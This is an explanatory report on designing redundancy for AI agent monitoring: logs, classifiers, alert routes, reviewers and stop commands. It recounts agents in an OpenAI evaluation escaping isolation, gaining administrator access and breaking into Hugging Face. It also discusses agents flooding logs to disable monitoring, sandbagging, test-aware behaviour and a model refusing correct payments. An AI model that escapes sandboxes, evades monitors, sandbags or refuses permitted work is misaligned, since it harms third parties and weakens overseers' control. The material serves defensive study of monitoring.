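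*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also proposes planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, which amounts to a proof test for people. Planted errors test only how reviewers handle the cases that reach them, so somebody also has to examine a sample of the cases the monitor did not flag to estimate what it misses.

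### How OpenAI found out about its agents' attack

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They got past the controls that should have isolated them from the internet, and searched Hugging Face for material that could help them solve their tasks. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

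| Date | Event | Who looked, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent uses an improvised message board and reaches the internet against the rules | An internal team observes it |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual network scanning | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of an internal server that agents had overloaded | Responders find that agents had gained administrator access, and take the server offline |
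| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not yet know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | The security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders investigate and stop the active ExploitGym runs |
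| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left | The two companies compare notes, and OpenAI connects the incidents |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The discovery depended partly on luck, because the July 19 alert concerned a separate incident in which agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, since its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

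The earlier alerts fired, and people investigated them. On June 27, the on-call staff even identified the message board. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance in early July. The weak link at that point was human, both in the decision to let the run continue and in what the staff passed on.

OpenAI had a system that monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down while working, but had mainly applied it to employees' use of coding agents, not to research workloads such as ExploitGym. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. The alerts therefore came from a tool that monitored the network and user accounts, not the agents' reasoning.

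OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says that, in preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI examined. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, concentrating on July 7–13. Redwood says they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their task. An earlier page would also have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently from the staff on June 27.

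Stopping the models also took time, and a stop command can miss models if the list of what to stop is incomplete. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads that used the family of research models involved. It then found another version of the model still running with little traffic, and shut that down on July 29.

### OpenAI's new commitments

OpenAI says it now aims to monitor the reasoning in every workload where a model has access to tools. It has already extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and has announced that it is putting significantly more computing power into the work.

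The plan also covers alert routing, the reviewer and the stop command:

- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a concern. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the paged teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page, and tools to halt all runs of a given kind at once.
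- Automated probes will regularly test whether the controls still work.

The rule on pausing is the most important change. In June, the staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now they must pause it unless they can show that the alert is false. The human link therefore fails closed when the reviewers are unsure. Until the automatic shutdown is ready, however, it won't fail closed when they don't answer.

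The 30-minute notification window starts when the monitor flags the activity, not when the agent acts. More than an hour can pass between the action and the pause, even if every target is met. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents reached the internet on July 8 and the break-in began on July 11. It is far too slow to stop a single tool call that does irreversible damage.

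### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires logging and resilience only for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) sets out the duties in Articles 9 to 15, which include record-keeping (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14) and robustness (Article 15).

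Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risky situations and support monitoring while the system is in use. The article does not require a second copy of the log or an alarm when logging stops.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but doesn't require it. It also doesn't set a failure rate, test interval or repair time. The machinery and process-plant standards are much more helpful for deciding whether a single channel is enough.

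Punzi and colleagues explain that a provider who builds a high-risk system on another company's model is responsible for the finished system's compliance, but may not get the necessary technical information from the model's developer. For example, a recruitment firm can log what it sends to the model and what comes back, but may have no access to the reasoning in between.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported these dates in its July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

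Many agents will remain outside these rules, because an agent that only helps programmers write ordinary software is not normally a high-risk system. Küsters also thinks the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If that reading is right, Articles 12 and 15 would not have covered the evaluation either.

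## Which links in an AI monitoring stack need redundancy, and which can be single with an alarm?

No established standard answers this question for AI agents. The single-failure criterion and the rules that permit single channels come from the design of reactors, machines and process plants, so applying them to AI monitoring is reasoning by analogy. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on validating AI agents, found that few papers with a mainly regulatory focus contribute a monitor for running systems. How to connect monitoring records to documented regulatory claims remains an open question.

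Some developers and researchers have tried parts of the same approach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls that should still block unauthorized access after any single break-in. This is close to the nuclear single-failure criterion, except that the failure is a break-in rather than a broken part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a looser rule for the company's protections as a whole, under which the other layers should help to prevent harm, limit it or alert staff if one layer fails. An alert alone would not satisfy the single-failure criterion.

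OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, call safety cases "an aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI acknowledges in the guidelines how hard it is to make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) applies ideas from functional safety to robots that work near people. A language model helps turn safety rules into constraints, and the safety agent runs on two redundant computers in parallel. The second computer protects against a broken chip, but not against a rule that the language model translated incorrectly.

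*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) comes closest to a redundancy analysis of AI monitors. It uses a theory from distributed computing that lists which components may fail together, instead of counting how many may fail.

### Five questions for each link

The earlier sections suggest five questions to ask about each link:

1. Does the safety function need the link, or does only the record need it? A link that serves only the record can usually be single with an alarm.
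2. What reveals a failure of the link, and how soon? If nothing does, the analyst has to assume that the link has already failed.
3. Can the system hold the agent when the link fails? If it can, one link that fails closed is enough to deal with outages.
4. If it can't, is the repair short compared with the time to harm? If so, staff can repair the link, check what the agent did in the meantime and undo the damage.
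5. Could one cause both break the link and create the demand? If so, the link needs a backup that the same cause can't disable, however rare outages are.

On question 4, a repaired log link can still deliver the records from the outage, provided that the sender has kept them.

### A hypothetical agent that maintains customer records

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's customer database can permanently delete records immediately or archive them, in which case the database erases them after 30 days. The monitoring system has to stop an unrequested deletion before it happens, but it has 30 days to reverse an unrequested archiving.

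The program that runs the agent sends each deletion to a classifier and waits for the verdict. It also logs every tool call. A second classifier reads the log once an hour and alerts a reviewer to suspicious archiving, which the reviewer can reverse. If the agent misbehaves in some other way, the reviewer can stop it.

| Link | Which harm needs it? | What reveals a failure? | Hold the agent or repair the link? | What could also create the demand? | Verdict |
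|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log capture | Archiving | Daily comparison with the database's own list of changes | Repair, well within 30 days | A new tool that nobody connected to the monitoring | Single, with the comparison |
| Log transport | Archiving | Sequence numbers and a heartbeat, within minutes | Repair; hold if the sender runs out of storage | A runaway agent that floods the log | Single, with an alarm |
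| Action-blocking classifier | Deletion | Outage: no verdict within seconds. Miss: planted test cases, but only for similar cases | Hold all deletions | An unfamiliar kind of request | Single for outages; a different second barrier for misses |
| After-the-fact classifier | Archiving | Outage: a heartbeat and a count of records read. Miss: planted cases and random samples | Repair, then reread the log | An update that changes how the agent behaves | Single for outages; a different second check for misses |
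| Alert route | Archiving | No acknowledgement before the deadline | Hold after the deadline | A network fault that also confuses the agent | Single, with a deadline |
| Reviewer | Archiving, and deletions on hold | A missed deadline; planted cases | Deletions stay on hold | A burst of harmful actions that overloads the reviewer | A deputy, and two approvals for mass deletions |
| Stop command | Any harm that gets past the classifiers | Regular drills | Neither is possible in time | An agent that damages the system carrying the command | Two different ways to stop |

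These conclusions depend on the details of the example. If archived records disappeared after an hour instead of 30 days, the log and everything that reads it would need much more protection.

### The log links

Comparing the log with the database's own list of changes each day reveals actions that weren't logged. If the log lists 40 archived records and the database lists 43, the log missed three. The agent needs its own database account so that its changes aren't mixed up with the staff's.

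*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes an exact version of this check, in which the log and the observed changes must match in both directions. A change without a log entry points to a gap in the recording, while an entry without a change means the action failed or the entry is false. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) argues that a system can detect such failures only if it has a log, an independent source of changes and a program that compares the two.

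That paper also links each log entry to the previous one with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. If someone edits an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for a similar purpose. Both measures protect existing records, but neither can reveal an action that nobody recorded.

The comparison also works only for actions that change something. If the agent copies customer data and sends it elsewhere, the database looks the same afterwards. To detect that, the company needs an independent record of network traffic or of database reads.

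Sequence numbers let the receiver detect missing records. If it gets records 1, 2 and 4, it can report that 3 is missing. But if the link fails after record 4, the numbers have no gap. The sender therefore also sends a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals that includes the latest sequence number, and the receiver raises an alarm if two in a row fail to arrive. The heartbeat has to start where the records start and follow the same route, since otherwise it may keep arriving when the records don't.

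The alarm should also run on a different machine from the link it checks. Wu notes that the observer and the watchdog that checks it share one computer, so both stop when the computer sleeps.

With these checks, one log pipeline is enough here. The sender keeps each record until the receiver confirms it, and a repair within a day still leaves about 29 days to reverse any archiving. The system needs to hold the agent only if the sender is about to run out of storage.

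### The classifiers

The action-blocking classifier should fail closed. If no verdict arrives within, say, 5 seconds, the deletion doesn't go ahead. *APEXA* (2026) applies a similar principle to an agent that processes data from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces X-rays. The gateway between the model and its tools can silently drop a tool call, so a guard in ordinary code rejects any result that didn't come from an executed call, reports that there is no result, and forces a retry.

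A second copy of the classifier would reduce interruptions, but it isn't necessary for safety during an outage. Even when the classifier is running and responds within a second, it may miss a harmful deletion, and nothing else would then stop the deletion.

A second barrier should therefore not depend on the same judgement. For example, the database could refuse to delete more than 20 records a day for the agent without human approval. It would be even better to let the agent archive records but not permanently delete them, so that the company has 30 days to correct a mistake instead of none. This restriction may be cheaper and more effective than any second classifier.

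The after-the-fact classifier doesn't need a backup for outages, because it can reread the log after a repair. To catch what the classifier misses, the system could send the staff responsible for each customer a weekly list of archived records, taken directly from the database. They would notice a missing customer independently of the classifier.

The interval between checks adds to the response time. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI reviews its most closely watched workloads at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An hourly check is fast enough for archiving.

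### Alerts, reviewers and the stop command

One alert route is acceptable if somebody has to acknowledge each alert by a deadline and the system pauses the agent when nobody does. The deadline can be much longer here than OpenAI's 30 minutes because the company has 30 days to reverse an archiving. It can allow a full working day, so the agent doesn't have to stop whenever an alert arrives at night.

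An acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen the alert. The decision needs its own deadline, because a reviewer could acknowledge the alert and then go on leave without deciding what to do.

A missing reviewer mainly disrupts the service, because deletions stay on hold until someone approves them, and a deputy solves that. A careless reviewer is more dangerous, so mass deletions should need two approvals. The most likely common cause of failure is a burst of harmful actions, because it creates the need for review and fills the reviewer's queue at the same time. Limiting how many records the agent can archive per hour protects against both the harmful actions and the overloaded queue.

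The stop command has the strongest case for redundancy. People use it when the other protections have failed, so if it fails too, nothing else in the system can stop the agent, and there is no time for a repair. The company should have a second way to stop the agent that uses different equipment, such as revoking its database password.

The password could also expire every 10 minutes unless a separate system renews it. This works like the spring-loaded gas valve, since the agent loses its access if the renewal system breaks. Expiry doesn't help if the agent has found another password, so a drill should test whether all copies of the agent lose access.

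### Why a heartbeat cannot reveal a miss

The comparison with gas detectors and reactors fails in three ways. Checking that a classifier is running doesn't detect its mistakes. Harmful attempts may coincide with outages. And nobody knows the failure rates well, partly because they change with each new model.

A puff of test gas will reveal whether a gas detector has stopped sensing gas. Testing a classifier is less conclusive, because it can recognise a thousand kinds of harmful request and still fail on the next one. Its overall miss rate may be measurable, but no alarm can alert staff when it misses a particular case. Under the rule for nondetectable failures, the analyst must therefore assume that a miss has already happened and ask what else would stop the harm.

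Planted test cases are the nearest equivalent to a proof test. The team sends an invented harmful request through the whole chain, with a dummy database at the end, and checks that the right person receives the alert. Wu mentions 67 automated checks that had been running on empty text for months, a fault that one planted case per check should have exposed.

Even a perfect score on planted cases leaves the classifier's miss rate quite uncertain. If it catches all of 30 cases, the team can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such cases. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300. These limits apply only to requests that resemble the planted ones.

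Teams can also check a random sample of the cases that a monitor didn't flag. The first layer of OpenAI's system consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can recognise unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer. (The most closely watched workloads skip the probes and go straight to that layer.)

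This sample is a weak barrier because a harmful case that the probes miss has a 95% chance of never reaching the next layer. It is more useful for finding a recurring type of miss. After 14 such misses, there is about an even chance that the sample included at least one, and after 59 the chance is about 95%. The next layer must then detect it. A company with two harmful attempts a year would learn almost nothing this way.

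OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in September 2026 a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This real incident is better evidence than a replay of an old one, because nobody knew in advance what to look for. But it is a single success, and the list of detected incidents can't include any that the monitors missed.

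### Outages and misses in figures

Suppose the customer-records agent makes two harmful attempts a year, and logging is down for a total of two hours a year, with the records from those hours permanently lost. All figures here are illustrative.

| Assumption | Attempts per year that get through | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| Outages have nothing to do with the attempts | 0.0005 | 2,200 years |
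| One attempt in twenty coincides with an outage | 0.1 | 10 years |
| The classifier misses one attempt in ten | 0.2 | 5 years |

The first figure is 2 attempts multiplied by the fraction of the year without logging, which is 2 hours out of 8,760. If that figure is right, a second log pipeline would be a waste of money, because even a perfect one would prevent only 0.0005 harmful attempts a year. Reducing the classifier's miss rate from 10% to 9% would prevent 0.02, about 40 times as many.

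The second figure is about 220 times higher, even though the log is down for the same two hours. This can happen in several ways. An agent that goes wrong may flood the log with records until it fails, then do something harmful while it is down. A failed network connection may cut off the log and also return errors to the agent, which then tries unusual ways to finish its task. An attacker may deliberately switch off the logging. In the incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents overloaded an internal server until it failed, so an agent could plausibly disable part of its own monitoring.

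In such cases a second pipeline helps only if whatever made the first one fail can't also affect the second. Two pipelines on one network, or two that the agent has permission to change, may fail together. Hiding the monitoring's status from the agent is also sensible, because otherwise it could wait for an outage.

The company can't tell from its own records which of the two figures is closer to the truth. Even if one attempt in twenty fell in an outage, at two attempts a year it would take ten years on average to see a single coincidence. It is safer to assume some dependence and look for shared causes than to rely on the tiny first figure.

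### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Most classifiers produce a score, and the alert threshold determines which scores raise an alarm. Operators who set the threshold by feel don't know how many harmful cases it will miss. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for choosing a threshold that keeps either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate below a target.

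To limit misses, the team collects harmful examples, runs the classifier on them and picks the least sensitive threshold that satisfies this condition:

**(missed examples + 1) / (all harmful examples + 1) ≤ target miss rate**

With 99 harmful examples and a target of 10%, the threshold is allowed to miss up to 9 of them. With a target of 1%, it must catch all 99. With only 20 examples, the team can't set a target below about 4.8%, however good the classifier is. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next harmful case as a miss, which compensates for the limited number of examples.

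This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the team might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a 1% target, this version would require about 300 harmful examples without a miss instead of 99.

Both versions assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. This is hard to satisfy when the company sees two real attempts a year, because collecting 99 would take about 50 years, so most examples will be invented or borrowed from other systems. The guarantee no longer applies if a new model behaves differently or an attacker looks for requests that the classifier misses, and the method raises no alarm when this happens.

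The guarantee also holds only on average across all types of harm. If nine in ten examples are mass deletions and the rest are subtle changes to customer names, a classifier could catch every mass deletion, miss every subtle change and still meet a target miss rate of about 10%.

Calibration also can't improve a poor signal. Schirmer and colleagues used the method to flag wrong solutions to mathematical problems. At a target false alarm rate of about 30%, a separate checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. The solving model's own confidence in each word, which takes less compute to obtain, caught only about half. With the same signal, a lower miss rate always means more false alarms, so a monitoring team can set only one of the two rates.

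On the mathematical problems, these monitors typically raised the alarm about halfway through a solution. An alarm at that point can still stop a wrong answer before it is finished, but an agent may already have made a harmful tool call. The target for an action-blocking classifier should therefore apply to each action before it happens, not to the run as a whole.

### Where more copies of a monitor cannot help

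Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the evidence a monitor needs to catch an error. Suppose an assistant tells a customer, "Your delivery address is 12 Mill Lane." If the assistant has mixed up two customers, the address belongs to someone else, but the sentence looks the same either way. A monitor that reads only this conversation can't detect the error.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, turns this into a limit on how well any monitor can do with one transcript:

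**Balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV**

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean conversations it approves, so guessing gives 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much transcripts with a leak differ from those without one. It is 0 if the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. If TV is 0.4, no monitor can exceed 70% balanced accuracy.

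The limit applies to any monitor, however capable. It also applies to a hundred monitors that vote on the same transcript, because adding monitors doesn't supply evidence that the transcript lacks.

In Xu's experiments, though, the monitors also failed to use evidence they had. Nine language models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, checked conversations for leaked data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak, while the models averaged 60.9%. When Xu added one sentence to the instructions asking whether the value was of the right kind, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. These are older models, and newer ones may do better without the hint. Still, it is worth improving the instructions before adding a second monitor.

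When the single transcript contained no evidence of a leak, the monitor's system ran the request again with the other customer's data changed. If the answer changed too, the data had leaked.

| What the monitor received | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% |
| One transcript, and instructions to imagine a second run | 50.4% |
| Two real runs | 65.8% |
| Two real runs and an explicit rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

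So the second channel has to supply new evidence, and the monitor has to use it correctly. Language models rarely word an answer the same way twice, so the monitor needs a rule for which part to compare. When it compared only the requested value, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When it looked for any difference, it caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean conversations.

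Xu suggests that the same limit applies to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and to models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both involve a difference between two runs, but Xu tested neither, so they are only analogies so far. A second run may also reveal less in these cases, because a model that recognises it as a test can behave well.

Zanolini reaches a similar conclusion about evidence, based on experiments on payment approval. The experiments used twelve small monitors from four model families, which read three different sources, such as the invoice and the company's own list of suppliers. False evidence that deceived a monitor into approving a fraud affected only monitors that read the same source, so three excellent models that read one forged invoice count as one monitor.

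Zanolini then compared two ways of combining the verdicts. One counted approvals, and the other approved a payment only if the monitors in favour had read at least two sources. They were equally safe on new data, but counting sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule for counting votes blocked 7.4%. At 200 correct payments a day, that is about 2 needless interruptions instead of 15.

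In the worst attack Zanolini measured, the monitors that would still approve a correct payment all read a single source, so no rule for combining the twelve verdicts could be both safe and useful. Adding a conventional program that compares the payment details with the records solved this problem, because persuasive wording can't affect its result. The approach also depends on independent records, which a company has for payments but may not have for judgements such as whether code is harmful.

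The choice of model still matters when monitors use different sources. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes treating monitors from one model family as highly correlated unless measurements show otherwise. In the earlier formula, this means a beta of up to 100%, at which the monitors always fail together. This is a sensible starting point, since a company that assumes too much correlation only overspends on diversity.

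### Failure rates that change with the model

Gas detector makers can draw on years of field data, but their failure rate estimates may still be wrong by a factor of three. An AI monitor's failure rate depends on both the monitor and the model it monitors, and companies replace both several times a year.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how quickly old evidence can lose its value. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the existing evaluations had not covered. Those evaluations were not necessarily bad, but they had measured failures of a different kind of model. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task instead of single steps. OpenAI then restored limited access.

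Changing the monitor can matter just as much. In an exploratory test, Zanolini gave four large models correct payments whose evidence looked tampered with. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 30% of them, and the other three models refused none. A company that switched from one of the other three to Opus might see far more false alarms in such cases, even if it changed nothing else in its system.

A new model should therefore count as a new component. The team should rerun the planted cases and recalibrate the threshold before relying on the earlier decision about redundancy. It can also run a new monitor on trial, without letting the monitor's output affect anything. On the first day of such a trial, Wu's observer misclassified ordinary star ratings as repeated filler text, a false alarm that would have recurred daily. But a trial that raises no alarms is no evidence about whether the monitor misses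 real problems.

Because the rates are so uncertain, a calculated probability of failure on demand shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether an AI monitor can be single. The design should still be acceptable if the real miss rate is several times higher than estimated. In the customer-records example, limiting the agent to archiving passes this test fairly well, because staff have 30 days to notice what the classifier missed.

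### The price of failing closed

If the action-blocking classifier fails closed, no deletion goes ahead while it is down. This removes most of the uncertainty about outages, because nobody needs to estimate how often they coincide with harmful attempts. If the agent makes 200 legitimate deletions a day and the classifier is down for two hours a year, failing closed delays only about 17 deletions a year on average.

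False alarms take much more reviewer time. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate deletions, it puts 730 a year on hold, which take about 61 hours to review at 5 minutes each. If lowering the miss rate raises the false alarm rate to 5%, the reviews take about 300 hours. At some point the reviewers will start approving without reading, or a manager will switch the classifier off. Once that happens, the strict classifier protects less than a somewhat less sensitive one that people still use.

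Stopping a whole system is far more disruptive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and a significant number of workloads stayed on hold longer. After the September incident, it paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune. These pauses followed serious incidents and were meant to fix weaknesses, so they are not typical of a brief monitor outage, but they show why a company would hesitate to let one failed heartbeat stop everything. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

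During an outage, the system can usually hold only irreversible actions and let the agent continue to read records, draft changes and archive within its hourly limit, much as a train with a brake warning can continue at low speed. The broader stop can wait until the outage has lasted long enough to threaten the 30 days, or until there are signs that someone caused it deliberately.

Failing closed also gives attackers a way to disrupt the service, since anyone who can crash the classifier or trigger false alarms can halt the deletions. For a customer database, halting deletions is normally better than losing the records. But failing closed would be a bad choice for an agent that keeps a hospital's appointment system or a power network running, because the interruption itself may cause harm. That work needs a safe way to continue without the monitor, such as handing it over to staff or a simple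 program. If there isn't one, the company needs a second monitor.

Even in the database, an abrupt stop can do damage. If the agent is halfway through moving records between tables, some may be duplicated and others lost. The company should therefore group such steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or reverses as a whole, so there is always a safe state to return to.
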